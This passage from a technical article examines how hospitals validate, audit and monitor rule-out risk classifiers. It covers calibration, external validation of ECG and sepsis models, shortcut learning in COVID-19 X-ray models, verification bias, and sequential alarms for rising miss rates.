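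Studies usually also report a calibration intercept, estimated with the slope fixed at 1. By Van Calster and colleagues' convention, a negative intercept means predictions are too high overall. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* uses the opposite sign, so it's worth checking which convention a study follows.

Moderate calibration requires predicted and observed risk to agree at every level of prediction, not just on average. A rule-out that relies on predicted risks needs moderate calibration. When it holds, everyone below a 2% threshold belongs to a group whose true rate is below 2%, so following the predictions can't do more harm on average than testing everyone, at the hospital's own exchange rate. *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty*, a review of models for joint-replacement surgery, describes moderate calibration as the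 level that guarantees non-harmful decisions.

Strong calibration requires the right risk for every combination of patient characteristics. Van Calster and colleagues call it utopian.

### Reading the curve near the threshold

A calibration curve plots the observed share of ill patients against the predicted risk. In their 2024 guidance, Van Calster and colleagues consider 32 performance measures and recommend that every study report the AUROC, a calibration curve, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit, and a plot showing the predicted risks of ill and healthy patients separately.

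Single-number summaries are a poor substitute for the curve. The expected calibration error, for example, averages the gaps between predicted and observed risk, weighted by the size of each group. For the version of the model that predicts 9% and 35.3% for the upper groups, it is only 0.9 percentage points, but a hospital with a 2% threshold would still miss 69 people. Van Calster and colleagues also advise against the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, an older check that gives a p-value but not the size or direction of the error. In a small study, researchers can easily mistake a non-significant result for proof of good calibration.

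A rule-out depends on the part of the calibration curve that covers predicted risks of a few per cent or less, which is estimated from very few ill patients. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the disease and 200 without. In the population above, a sample with 200 ill patients would contain about 2,000 people, but only about 12 of the 200 would have a predicted risk of 1%. If a study had 100 patients with that prediction and their true risk was 3%, there would be about a one in five chance that at most one of them was ill, and the curve would not show that the model had underestimated their risk. A useful plot therefore enlarges the range around the threshold, shows confidence intervals there, and never groups people from both sides of the threshold together.

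Choosing between two versions of a model by accuracy can lead a hospital to keep the worse one. When Van Calster and colleagues corrected ADNEX's probabilities to fit the new patients, the model detected more of the cancers at the usual 10% threshold, but its accuracy and most other summaries of correct classification got worse. Accuracy treats a missed cancer and an unnecessary operation as equally bad, whereas a 10% threshold treats the missed cancer as nine times worse.

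### What a new threshold can repair

A hospital can prevent the misses in the four-group example by setting a new threshold from labelled cases, without correcting the probabilities. With a 1% budget for the miss rate and a large enough sample, the new threshold would fall between 0.1% and 1% and rule out only the first group. Because the ranking is correct, this requires no more tests than a well-calibrated model would.

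The repair leaves more people to test when a model underestimates risk for only some patients, because the model then ranks patients in the wrong order. Suppose 10,000 men and 10,000 women each have the mix of true risks in the table. The model is right about the men but gives the women a third of their true risk, and the hospital has set a generous 7% budget for the miss rate. With correct predictions, the hospital could rule out 10,000 people and miss 6.9% of the ill. With the faulty predictions, men whose true risk is 3% get the same score as women whose true risk is 9%. The hospital has to test both of these groups to stay within its budget, so it can rule out only 8,000 people.

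The classifier stays within its risk budget, but this requires testing 2,000 more people. The overall miss rate is 3.9%, but it is 6.9% for women and 0.9% for men. Setting a threshold on the whole population can't correct this difference.

A risk budget cannot protect patients unlike those in the sample. External validation checks for this problem by running the same model, with the same threshold, on patients from another place or time.

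### A heart-attack model moves from Korea to Europe

In *External validation of an artificial intelligence–based ECG algorithm*, Champetier, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested AiTiA MI, software from the Korean company Medical AI that estimates the probability of a heart attack from a ten-second electrocardiogram (ECG). Its developers had set two thresholds using data from Korean patients. A score below 2% rules out a heart attack, and a score of 41.8% or more rules one in. The developers had aimed for a sensitivity of 99%.

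Champetier and colleagues applied the unchanged software to stored ECGs from two groups of European emergency patients with chest pain. APACE was an international study that required patients' consent, and APACE-Light included all eligible patients at one hospital in Basel. Experts reviewed the full records, including repeated troponin measurements, to decide who had had a heart attack. The doctors treating the patients never saw the software's scores.

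| | APACE | APACE-Light |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 5,031 | 7,565 |
| Share with a heart attack | 19% | 18% |
| AUROC | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Calibration slope | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Ruled out | 706 (14%) | 1,437 (19%) |
| Heart attacks missed | 23 | 34 |
| Sensitivity (95% interval) | 97.6% (96.5–98.5%) | 97.5% (96.6–98.3%) |
| Negative predictive value | 96.7% | 97.6% |

The AUROC had been 0.91 in Korea. The miss rate in Europe was about 2.5%, compared with the developers' target of 1%, and neither interval for sensitivity includes 99%. Champetier and colleagues tried lower thresholds, but none brought both the sensitivity and the negative predictive value above 99%.

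All 706 people ruled out in APACE had a predicted risk below 2%, yet 3.3% of them were having a heart attack. Champetier and colleagues describe the calibration as acceptable overall and note that the software overestimated risks above 20%. That is fair for the whole curve, but the slope of 0.66 suggests that the software underestimated low risks, the range in which it rules people out, and the 3.3% heart attack rate supports this.

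The mix of heart attacks explains part of the shortfall. In a type 1 heart attack, a clot usually blocks an artery. In a type 2 heart attack, the heart gets too little oxygen for some other reason, such as very low blood pressure. The software missed 1.3% of type 1 heart attacks in both groups but about 7% of type 2. Type 2 made up 5% of heart attacks in the Korean data and about 20% in Europe. With the Korean mix and the same sensitivity for each type, the European miss rate would have been about 1.6%, so the mix accounts for a little more than half of the shortfall. Champetier and colleagues suggest that other illnesses, noise in the ECGs and different interpretations of the definition of a heart attack may also have contributed.

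Comparing prevalence would not have predicted this, since 23% of the Korean patients had heart attacks, close to the European figures. A difference in prevalence can even mislead about the direction of a model's error. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for narrowed heart arteries that researchers developed on patients of whom 31% had the condition. The model overestimated risk in Innsbruck, although the higher prevalence there, 44%, might have led one to expect an underestimate.

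How a study recruits patients can matter as much as the country it recruits them in. Heart attacks with the classic ECG pattern, which are the easiest for this software to detect, made up 35% of heart attacks in APACE-Light but 16% in APACE. Champetier and colleagues attribute the differences between cohorts partly to the need for consent, which is presumably hard to get from someone on the way to emergency treatment.

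Troponin alone, measured on arrival, had an AUROC of 0.94 in APACE and 0.93 in APACE-Light. The team also used the ECG software first, then applied a standard troponin cut-off to the patients it left undecided. Together, the two steps ruled out 1,641 APACE patients with a sensitivity of 97.5%, which implies about 24 misses. The software missed 23 among the 706 people it ruled out, so troponin can have missed only about one among the other 935. The ECG rule-out saves time, since a troponin result often takes more than an hour, but it is hard to see what else it adds. Champetier and colleagues conclude that the software should support troponin testing, not replace it, and that its main use may be to find patients with blocked arteries quickly.

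### The Epic Sepsis Model

Hundreds of American hospitals were using the Epic Sepsis Model before its best-known external validation. Epic, a supplier of electronic health records, built the model to warn staff about patients at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) reports that Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019.

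Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays. At the alert threshold the researchers studied, the model missed 1,709 of these cases (67%). It flagged 6,971 stays, of which only 12% involved sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* notes that the model was less accurate than earlier reports had claimed.

Among the patients the model didn't flag, 5.4% had sepsis, compared with 6.6% of all patients, so the absence of an alert was almost no reassurance. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. It could have helped some of them, but it issued 38 alerts for each such patient.

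Results elsewhere varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external validations with AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The model keeps updating its score, and many studies judge it by each patient's highest score. This gives patients who stay longer more chances to trigger an alert, which may explain some of the variation. Hospitals also differ. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions at once, where a good warning would be most valuable.

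Epic then released a second version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2026, covers 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, which suggests the model improved, though the earlier studies used different hospitals. The model still produced many alerts, few of them correct, and its performance still varied widely between institutions. The researchers recommend that each hospital validate the model locally. An Epic spokesperson told the journalist Anuja Vaidya that this matches the company's advice and that the current version has built-in features for adapting it to each site.

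### Shortcut learning in COVID-19 X-rays

The ECG software and the sepsis model both detect some disease, but less well in some places than in others. A worse possibility is shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a feature that is unrelated to the disease and accompanies it in the training data but not in the clinic.

In early COVID-19 research, models were almost bound to learn where an X-ray came from instead of how to recognize the disease. Developers often took X-rays of people with COVID-19 from one place and X-rays of people without it from another. Any consistent difference between the places, such as the X-ray machine or the lettering on the image, then separated the two groups perfectly.

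DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced the usual design to see what such models learn. Their first data set combined 408 COVID-19 images, mostly from scientific papers and websites, with 112,120 images from one American hospital. Their second used positive and negative images from the same region of Spain, though not from the same set of hospitals or the same period. A model trained on the first set did well on new images from that set but lost half of its predictive performance on the second. Models trained on the second set also did badly on the first, so taking all the images from one region had not solved the problem.

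DeGrave and colleagues then looked for the cause. Simpler models failed in the same way, and so did models tested only on COVID-19 images in which a radiologist had seen signs of the disease. Maps of the image areas that most influenced the predictions often highlighted the letters that mark a patient's left or right side. When the researchers swapped these markers between a positive and a negative image, the predicted odds of COVID-19 fell for the positive image and rose for the negative one. Moving the collarbone area to the top edge of the image also raised the predicted odds, because patients' positions differed between the sources.

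In *Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning*, Dhont, Wolfs and Verhaegen (2022) ran a harsher test by exchanging the sources of the two classes. They trained four networks with COVID-19 images from an online compilation and negative images from Spanish hospitals. On new images from those sources, sensitivity was between 84% and 94%. When the positive images came from Spain and the negative ones from the compilation, it fell to between 4% and 8%, so the networks missed more than nine in ten COVID-19 cases. When the training images for both classes came from the same group of Spanish hospitals, sensitivity was only 59% to 71%, but it stayed about the same on images from elsewhere.

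*Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues, 2021) lists a dozen studies that compared X-rays of adults with COVID-19 to X-rays of children aged one to five. A model could do well on such data by another shortcut, measuring the size of the chest. In the paper's own experiments with adults, one model had an AUROC of 1.00 on familiar sources and 0.38 on unfamiliar ones.

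Roberts, Driggs and colleagues reviewed the published models about a year into the pandemic. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (Selby, González Solares and colleagues, 2025) summarises the result as a lack of clinically viable models and names shortcut learning as a major reason.

The COVID-19 Radiography Database, on which Joshi, Kiyani, Zhu and their colleagues demonstrated their decision methods, has the same weakness. A model can separate most of the diagnoses by recognising the source of the images, because the database merges several public collections. The COVID-19 images came mainly from Spanish and German hospitals, with others from papers and websites. The pneumonia images came from a collection of young children's X-rays. The lung-opacity images and most of the normal ones came from an American collection, so recognising the source would not separate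 those two groups.

The limits could hold even if the model relied on shortcuts, because the researchers drew their threshold-setting and test images from the same database, making the two samples exchangeable. But a 2% violation rate on this database gives a hospital no reason to expect 2% among its own patients, whose X-rays all come from the same few machines. If the hospital set a new threshold using its own labelled cases, the budget would hold again. Without the shortcut, though, the model would probably rank patients much less accurately, and many more of them would need tests.

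### Checks that expose these faults

The most informative check is to run the unchanged model and threshold on consecutive patients at a new site, with enough ill patients to measure the miss rate. If the results are poor and developers retrain the model on data from that site, they need another site, or at least new patients, for the next test. Ben Ahmed and colleagues improved a model's accuracy at two new sources by retraining it on 80 images from each, but could not tell whether it had learned signs of disease or just the new sources' peculiarities.

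A table of results by subgroup should show how many people in each group were ill and how many of those the classifier missed, because groups with similar AUROCs can have different miss rates. In the European ECG study, the AUROC was similar for women and men, but women made up only 36% of the patients and had 32 of the 57 missed heart attacks. If heart attacks were equally common in both sexes, the miss rate was about 3.8% for women and 1.7% for men. If they were rarer in women, the gap was wider. Champetier and colleagues urge caution because the numbers are small, but a difference of this size deserves a larger study. Calibration should also be checked by subgroup, as the malnutrition study did for race, gender, hospital, hospital type and insurance type.

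Labels need an audit because a few errors can greatly distort a small measured miss rate. In the running example, the classifier misses 20 of 1,000 ill people. Suppose the records wrongly list 0.5% of the 9,000 healthy people, or 45, as ill. The classifier correctly rules out 40% of these 45, which adds 18 apparent misses and raises the measured miss rate from 2% to 3.6%. The opposite error is more dangerous because it hides real misses. If the records list half of the 20 missed patients as healthy, the measured rate falls to 1%. An audit should therefore recheck every apparent miss (38 files in the first case) and a random sample of the people whom the classifier ruled out and the records list as healthy.

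The information attached to images also needs checking. Selby and colleagues found that a standard description field gave the direction of the X-ray in only 56.5% of files, and that 2.9% of those entries would have labelled a side view as a frontal one. If a developer relied on that field to balance the views between ill and healthy patients, the model could still use the view as a shortcut for predicting illness.

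Source-prediction tests can reveal shortcuts in a dataset before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, took X-rays of healthy people, altered the contrast or sharpness of half of them, and trained networks to tell the two halves apart. These networks had learned nothing about disease, so they should not be able to separate COVID-19 patients from others. On three collections assembled by medical professionals, they performed near chance, with AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.56. On COVIDx, a widely used compilation of public images, the AUROCs were 0.84 for sharpness and 0.81 for contrast.

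As expected, a diagnostic model trained on COVIDx had an AUROC of 1.00 on its own test images and between 0.57 and 0.61 on the three other collections. A model trained on images from a single health system, whose positive and negative cases came from the same hospitals and months, had an AUROC of 0.78 on its own test images and between 0.75 and 0.79 elsewhere. For a task this hard, a perfect score on the developers' own data should raise the suspicion that the model will do worse on other data.

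Zhang and colleagues' test detects only differences in contrast and sharpness. Validation at a new site can also miss a shortcut if the new site's data contain the same one. DeGrave and colleagues found that patients' positions differed between COVID-19 and other images in both of their data sets, so part of the performance that remained on outside data may also have come from shortcuts. Changing the suspect feature, as they did with the side markers, tests whether a model depends on it even when every available data set has the same flaw.

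## Finding out what happened to people who were not tested

A hospital can count a miss only if someone later finds out that the person was ill. People who get the advice "additional testing" usually have a definitive test soon afterwards, but those who get "no action" go home, and in most cases nobody checks whether they were ill. The risk budget therefore limits errors in the group whose outcomes the hospital knows least about.

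### Verification bias

Suppose the hospital in the running example tests everyone the classifier flags. Doctors also decide to test 362 of the 3,620 people it rules out, and they find 2 of the 20 missed cases:

| | Tested and ill | Tested and healthy | Not tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additional testing | 980 | 5,400 | 0 |
| No action | 2 | 360 | 3,258 |

If the records count untested people as healthy, the miss rate appears to be 2 out of 982, or 0.2%, when it is really 2%. Leaving untested people out of the calculation gives the same 0.2%. This is verification bias, which arises because true disease status is known mainly for people who had the test.

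The usual correction, which the researchers Colin Begg and Robert Greenes proposed, assumes that untested people are ill as often as tested people who received the same advice:

estimated misses = people ruled out × (ill people found among them / number of them tested).

Here that is 3,620 × 2/362 = 20, which brings the miss rate back to 2%. If some of the flagged people also go untested, the same calculation estimates how many of them are ill.

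The correction can change a result greatly. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an invented example of cancer screening in 500 people. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy and 5 of those have cancer. The miss rate is 9% among people who had a biopsy, but 43% after the correction. In a real case, the correction lowered the sensitivity of a needle test for breast cancer from 97% to 86% (*Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*).

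The correction works only if, among people who got the same advice, the decision to test doesn't depend on whether they are ill. Doctors break this assumption when they choose whom to test using signs of illness that the classifier left out. If they had chosen their 362 patients this way and found 8 of the 20 missed cases, the correction would have estimated 80 misses instead of 20, and a miss rate of 7.5%. The false-omission rate among tested people has the same weakness. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that predictive values are unbiased if testing depends only on the classifier's result, but not if it also depends on other information about the patient.

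Even when the assumption holds, the corrected figure can depend on one or two people. In the running example, there is about a one-in-eight chance that 362 tests given at random would find none of the 20 missed cases, which would make the corrected miss rate zero. Cronin and Vickers describe a study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, which a single missed case would have lowered to 70%. In their simulations of a screening study with 5,000 people, of whom 10% had the definitive test, the corrected AUROC was about as imprecise as one from a study of 100 people who all had it.

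Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, applied the correction to a prostate cancer study in which 403 men had three screening tests. Of the 221 men with three negative results, only one had a biopsy, and he had it because separate software had flagged a suspicious area on his scan. A simple correction would therefore treat the other 220 as all ill or all healthy, depending on his result.

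### Heart-attack tests that doctors did not order

Verification bias also affects training. Developers usually have test results only for patients whom doctors chose to test, a problem that machine-learning researchers call selective labels. A model trained on those results may overestimate risk in untested patients, because doctors often decided against testing them for good reasons that the records don't show.

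Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, studied untested patients without guessing their test results. They used data from 246,265 emergency visits to a large American hospital between 2010 and 2015. Doctors ordered tests for blocked heart arteries (a stress test or cardiac catheterisation) after 2.9% of the visits. A model trained on earlier test results and patient outcomes estimated each patient's risk from 16,405 characteristics known at the start of the visit.

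If the model's predictions were right, testing the high-risk untested patients would produce 2,738 positive results, an implausible total about ten times what doctors had found in the same evaluation sample. When Mullainathan and Obermeyer added electrocardiograms, which doctors had seen but the original model did not use, the predicted risk fell for 97.5% of the patients who had one. They therefore used the model only to select groups of patients, and judged those groups by what happened to the patients in them.

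Among tested patients, about 1% of the tenth with the lowest predicted risk went on to have a blocked artery opened or bypassed, compared with 55% of the highest tenth. By the study's estimates of cost and benefit, 62% of the tests cost more than $150,000 per year of life saved. The average over all tests was $89,714, so the average alone would have hidden most of the over-testing.

Within 30 days, 1.1% of untested patients had died, developed a dangerous heart rhythm or received a late diagnosis of heart damage or blocked arteries. That is below the 2% at which common clinical rules recommend considering a test. But in the two highest-risk groups, which together made up 0.9% of untested patients, the rate was 8.3%.

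Doctors seem to have overlooked the risk in at least some high-risk untested patients, rather than recognising it and judging them too frail for invasive treatment. Mullainathan and Obermeyer looked at those who had not had an electrocardiogram, a cheap and harmless test that doctors order at the slightest suspicion of heart trouble. The event rate in this group was still 4.3%.

The study also compared patients who happened to arrive during shifts that ordered more or fewer tests. On average, the shift made no clear difference to health, but among the highest-risk fifth of patients, one-year mortality was about 2.5 percentage points lower on the shifts that tested most than on those that tested least. In the paper's example of a Monday evening, though, the top tenth of shifts tested 19.9% of the highest-risk patients and the bottom tenth 16.8%. Three extra tests per 100 patients could hardly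 prevent two or three deaths, so chance or other differences between shifts probably contributed.

The evidence that doctors both over-test and under-test doesn't depend on that estimate, and a cruder analysis of 4.4 million visits by Medicare patients showed the same pattern. The number of patients who should be tested but aren't is much less certain. Mullainathan and Obermeyer's estimates range from 16% to almost 100% of the number currently tested.

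### Follow-up through records and registries

A hospital can use the same approach for its classifier by looking up what happened to everyone the classifier ruled out. This requires no extra tests and covers the whole group. It works well when the risk budget limits serious events within a fixed period, as in the chest-pain surveys, because the records contain those events.

Follow-up is less reliable when the budget is for missed disease, because the disease is found only if it causes symptoms and someone records them. Mullainathan and Obermeyer could find deaths in national data, but they could see other events only if patients returned to the same health system. A national disease registry can include patients diagnosed elsewhere, but it misses an infection that clears up before anyone diagnoses it, even if the person has passed it on.

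People the classifier flags get a definitive test, which can find mild disease, whereas those it rules out get follow-up, which finds mainly serious cases. The calculated miss rate is then too low because it includes mild cases that the classifier detected but leaves out those that the classifier missed.

Delay is another drawback. With a 30-day follow-up, the hospital learns about a fault at least a month late, and for slow-growing cancers the delay may be years.

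### Testing a random share

Testing a random sample of the people the classifier ruled out makes the Begg and Greenes assumption true by design. Day and colleagues recommend this for screening studies. A hospital can also do it continuously as an audit.

In the running example, auditing 5% of the 3,620 people ruled out takes 181 tests and finds one missed case on average. The result of a single audit says little about the true rate of 2%:

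| Missed cases found | Chance of this result | Estimated miss rate | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 0% | 5.7% |
| 1 | 38% | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| 2 | 19% | 3.9% | 11.3% |

The hospital would need about 5,600 audit tests to have an 80% chance of showing that the miss rate is below 3%. At 181 tests per 10,000 patients, that would take about 310,000 patients. A small audit is better at catching large failures. If a software fault raised the miss rate to 20%, the same 5% audit would find about 10 missed cases among the next 10,000 patients.

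The hospital can find more missed cases with the same number of tests by testing a larger share of the people who scored just below the threshold. Suppose 16 of the 20 missed cases are among the 1,000 highest-scoring people ruled out. Testing 10% of those 1,000 and 3% of the rest takes about 179 tests and finds 1.7 missed cases on average instead of one. To keep the estimate of missed cases unbiased, the hospital counts each case found in the high-scoring group as 10 and each case found in the other group as about 33. The low-scoring group still needs some tests, because otherwise the audit could not detect serious errors there.

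An audit means testing people who are not expected to benefit, including about 180 healthy people for each missed case found. That may be acceptable for a blood or sputum test, but not for cardiac catheterisation, which can cause a stroke or kidney failure. People need to be able to refuse, and refusals can bring verification bias back. The audit will overestimate the miss rate if people who feel well are more likely to refuse, and underestimate it if seriously ill people can't come back for the test.

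When the definitive test is invasive, a reasonable compromise is to use records to follow up everyone who was not tested, give a random sample of them a safer test, and reserve the definitive test for those whose result is suspicious. The safer test will also miss some cases, so the hospital needs to know its sensitivity.

### Learning while testing

Audits and follow-up check a classifier that is already in use. Another approach is to start without a trained model and learn from each test result while deciding whom to test next. Greece faced a related problem when choosing which travellers to test for COVID-19.

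Baharav, Dragazis and Pacchiano (2025), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Sampled*, propose an algorithm for this called SCOUT. For each patient, it either orders a test and learns the answer, or predicts "healthy" or "sick" without one. The aim is to order as few tests as possible while satisfying

P(errors so far / patients so far ≤ α, at every point in time) ≥ 1 − δ.

With α = 5% and δ = 5%, there must be at least a 95% chance that the running error rate never exceeds 5%, even early on, when the algorithm knows little. SCOUT works as follows:

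1. It tests the first two patients.
2. From the test results so far, it estimates how each characteristic affects the chance of disease.
3. From the characteristics of both tested and untested patients, it estimates what kinds of patients to expect.
4. It works out how wide a band of uncertain scores it has to test to keep errors below α, then widens the band to allow for mistakes in its estimates.
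5. It tests the next patient if their score is inside the band. Otherwise, it predicts "sick" above the band and "healthy" below it.

The extra width shrinks as results accumulate. Baharav and colleagues compare SCOUT with a rule that is given the true disease probabilities and the true mix of patients from the start. They prove that over T patients, SCOUT needs only about √T more tests than that rule, ignoring constants and a slowly growing logarithmic factor. If it needed 1,000 extra tests for 10,000 patients, it would need about 2,000 for 40,000, so the number of extra tests per 100 patients would fall from 10 to 5.

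The proof assumes that the mix of patients never changes, that a logistic model (which turns a weighted sum of characteristics into a probability) describes the disease correctly, and that every test result is right. An epidemic almost always breaks the first assumption. Even in a stable population, SCOUT relies heavily on the logistic model because it stops testing people it classifies as healthy with high confidence. It can then estimate their risk only by extrapolating from people with less certain scores. If some illness produces very low scores, SCOUT could miss it indefinitely. A random audit of the people it clears would catch this, but would require some extra tests.

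The error limit α is also a poor risk budget for missed disease because it covers misses and false positives together, as the budget in the two-action X-ray experiment does. In the running example, α = 5% would allow the algorithm to miss half of the ill people. Baharav and colleagues describe separate limits for the two kinds of error as a simple extension for future work.

The evidence so far comes from simulations with two or eight patient characteristics and error limits of 5% or 10%. SCOUT's error rate started far below the limit and rose towards it without exceeding it. The all-knowing rule often exceeded the limit because it controls errors only on average. These results don't justify using SCOUT on patients, but they show that an algorithm can learn safely from a cold start if its assumptions hold.

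### What a hospital can watch without outcomes

After launch, a hospital can check the classifier's inputs and outputs every day without knowing who was ill. The inputs include patients' ages, missing blood results and the type of scanner. The outputs include the distribution of scores and the share of people ruled out. In the running example that share is 36.2%, and with 1,000 patients a week it should stay between about 33% and 39% in most weeks. A sudden fall to 25% would suggest that the patients, the equipment or the data feed had changed.

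These checks can easily fail to detect a rise in misses. Suppose a new form of the disease lowers the classifier's sensitivity from 98% to 90%. The miss rate becomes five times as high, but the classifier rules out only 80 more people in every 10,000. The share ruled out rises from 36.2% to 37.0%, a change too small to notice in the weekly figures.

Test results add a little information. In the same example, the share of flagged patients who are ill would fall from 15.4% to 14.3%. But lower disease prevalence could cause the same drop, so it can't show that misses have risen.

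Some methods try to estimate errors without outcomes. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) notes that these methods rely on assumptions about the model's calibration that are difficult to verify, and that they typically need large samples. The calibration assumptions are a particular problem for the hospital, because a loss of calibration is one of the faults it wants to detect.

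Even a count of known misses can mislead if testing habits change. Before launch, doctors in the running example tested 10% of the people the classifier would have ruled out and found 2 missed cases. If they come to trust the classifier and test only 2%, they will find 0.4 on average. The recorded miss rate then falls by 80% although the classifier is no better. A random audit avoids this because its size doesn't depend on how suspicious the doctors are.

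### Raising an alarm without crying wolf

An ordinary significance test allows a 5% chance of a false alarm each time it is run. A hospital that ran a new test on each month's audit results would have a 71% chance of at least one false alarm within two years if nothing was wrong. Sequential tests solve this by limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often the hospital checks the results.

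Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, use a method based on betting. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the error rate is above the budget ε. After each case whose outcome is known, the monitor multiplies the wealth by

1 + λ(z − ε),

where z is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the bet, chosen using only earlier cases. If the true error rate is within the budget, the gambler can't expect to make money. The chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ is then at most δ, so a hospital that accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm raises the alarm at 20.

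Suppose the hospital has a 1% budget for the false-omission rate, audits a random 5% of ruled-out people and always uses λ = 2. Each healthy person multiplies the wealth by 0.98 and each missed case multiplies it by 2.98. With four missed cases in the first 100 audit tests, the wealth at the end would be about 11. With five, it would be about 34, so the alarm would have gone off.

Keeping false alarms rare also delays real ones. If the false-omission rate jumped to 3% on the first day, meaning that the classifier missed about one in nine ill people, the alarm would go off after about 250 audit tests on average. At the 5% audit rate, the classifier would have assessed about 14,000 patients by then and missed about 150 who were ill. Auditing 20% instead would cut the number of patients assessed before the alarm by about three-quarters.

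Timans and colleagues show that detection takes longer when the change is small or happens late, because earlier good results have reduced the gambler's wealth. Using only recent cases speeds up detection but makes false alarms more likely. In their experiments on images and ship-engine data, the betting method detected changes sooner than the other methods with a false-alarm guarantee. Simply tracking the average error rate was faster but raised too many false alarms.

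The guarantee covers one threshold monitored over time. If a hospital ran separate monitors for 10 patient groups, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm could be as high as 50%. Raising each alarm level from 20 to 200 would bring that chance back to at most 5%, but real problems would take longer to detect. The guarantee also limits only false alarms, not missed ones, so the absence of an alarm doesn't prove that the classifier is safe.

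Zhang, Cai and colleagues try to get more out of a small audit by adding predictions for people who had no test. A second model guesses everyone's disease status, and the audit results correct its average error:

estimated error rate = rate according to the second model + (true rate − second model's rate, both among audited people).

The guarantee against false alarms holds however bad the second model is, as long as the audit is random. A good second model makes the estimate more precise, so the alarm can come sooner. In the paper's tests on images, language models and telecommunications, the method detected problems more quickly and accurately than existing methods.

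The gain for rule-outs may be smaller. If a second model could pick out the missed cases from the same data, it would be a better classifier, and the hospital should use it from the start. The method looks more promising if the second model can use later information, such as return visits and new prescriptions.

The two methods also monitor different things. Zhang, Cai and colleagues' method raises an alarm when the average error rate since launch exceeds the original rate by a chosen margin. If the miss rate was 2% for a year and then 6% for three months, that average would be only 2.8%. Timans and colleagues test whether the rate has been within the budget at every point, which better suits a hospital that wants to know whether the classifier is safe for today's patients.

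### Who should switch the classifier off

Neither paper specifies who should act on an alarm. Zhang, Cai and colleagues say only that the user may stop the system and retrain it. A named senior clinician responsible for patient safety should decide, and should be able to suspend the classifier without the agreement of its supplier or the team that introduced it. Those groups have reasons to dismiss an alarm, and doctors on the ward see too few missed cases to recognise a pattern. The hospital needs this arrangement whatever monitoring regulators require of the manufacturer.

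It should also agree on the signals before launch, when nobody yet has a result to defend. All "no action" advice should stop the same day if a sequential alarm on misses goes off, or if a known technical fault affects the scores, such as a laboratory reporting troponin in different units. With a known fault, there is no need to wait for patients to come to harm. An unexplained change in the inputs or the share ruled out is weaker evidence, and should lead to auditing more people while someone looks for the cause. A single missed case, however serious, should lead to a review of that case but not a stop, since the budget allows for some misses.

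The hospital should treat a lapse in the audit as a reason to suspend the classifier too. If staff shortages stop the audit tests for several months, no alarm can sound, and the classifier will appear to be working perfectly.

A hospital that suspends the classifier needs another way to decide which patients to test. Testing everyone would add 3,620 tests per 10,000 patients in the running example, an increase of 57%, which many laboratories couldn't handle. The alternative is for doctors to decide as they did before the classifier, so they need to stay in practice. Before switching the classifier back on, the hospital should find the cause, set a new threshold using recent patients with known outcomes, and restart the sequential test from 1.

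## Deciding whom to test in an epidemic

During an epidemic, a rise in prevalence can be enough to push a classifier over its risk budget. The table applies the running example's sensitivity of 98% and specificity of 40% to 10,000 patients at three prevalences:

| Prevalence | Ill | Missed | Miss rate | False-omission rate | Sent for testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 200 | 4 | 2% | 0.10% | 61% |
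| 10% | 1,000 | 20 | 2% | 0.55% | 64% |
| 20% | 2,000 | 40 | 2% | 1.23% | 68% |

The classifier would exceed a 1% limit on the false-omission rate once prevalence passed about 17%.

The miss rate stays at 2% because it depends only on people who are ill. If developers set the threshold using ill patients alone, the guarantee requires only that future ill patients are exchangeable with those in the sample. The number of healthy people can change without affecting the guarantee, as long as the disease still looks the same.

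Limits on error rates that also count healthy people become unreliable as infection spreads. Misses as a share of all patients rise tenfold between the first row and the last. The total error rate, which was limited in the two-action X-ray experiment, falls from 58.8% to 48.4% because there are fewer healthy people to test needlessly. Someone who watched only that rate would think the classifier had improved.

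Predicted risks also go out of date. If prevalence changes and nothing else does, each patient's odds of disease are multiplied by the new prevalence odds divided by the old ones. When prevalence goes from 10% to 20%, that factor is (0.2/0.8) / (0.1/0.9) = 2.25, so a patient with a predicted risk of 1% now has a risk of 2.2%. If the hospital's test threshold is 2%, it should now test this patient.

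### Reweighting old cases

A hospital that knows the current prevalence can correct for the change without collecting a new threshold-setting sample. It gives each ill person in the old sample a weight of new prevalence / old prevalence, and each healthy person a weight of (1 − new prevalence) / (1 − old prevalence). It then recalculates the error rates from the weighted counts.

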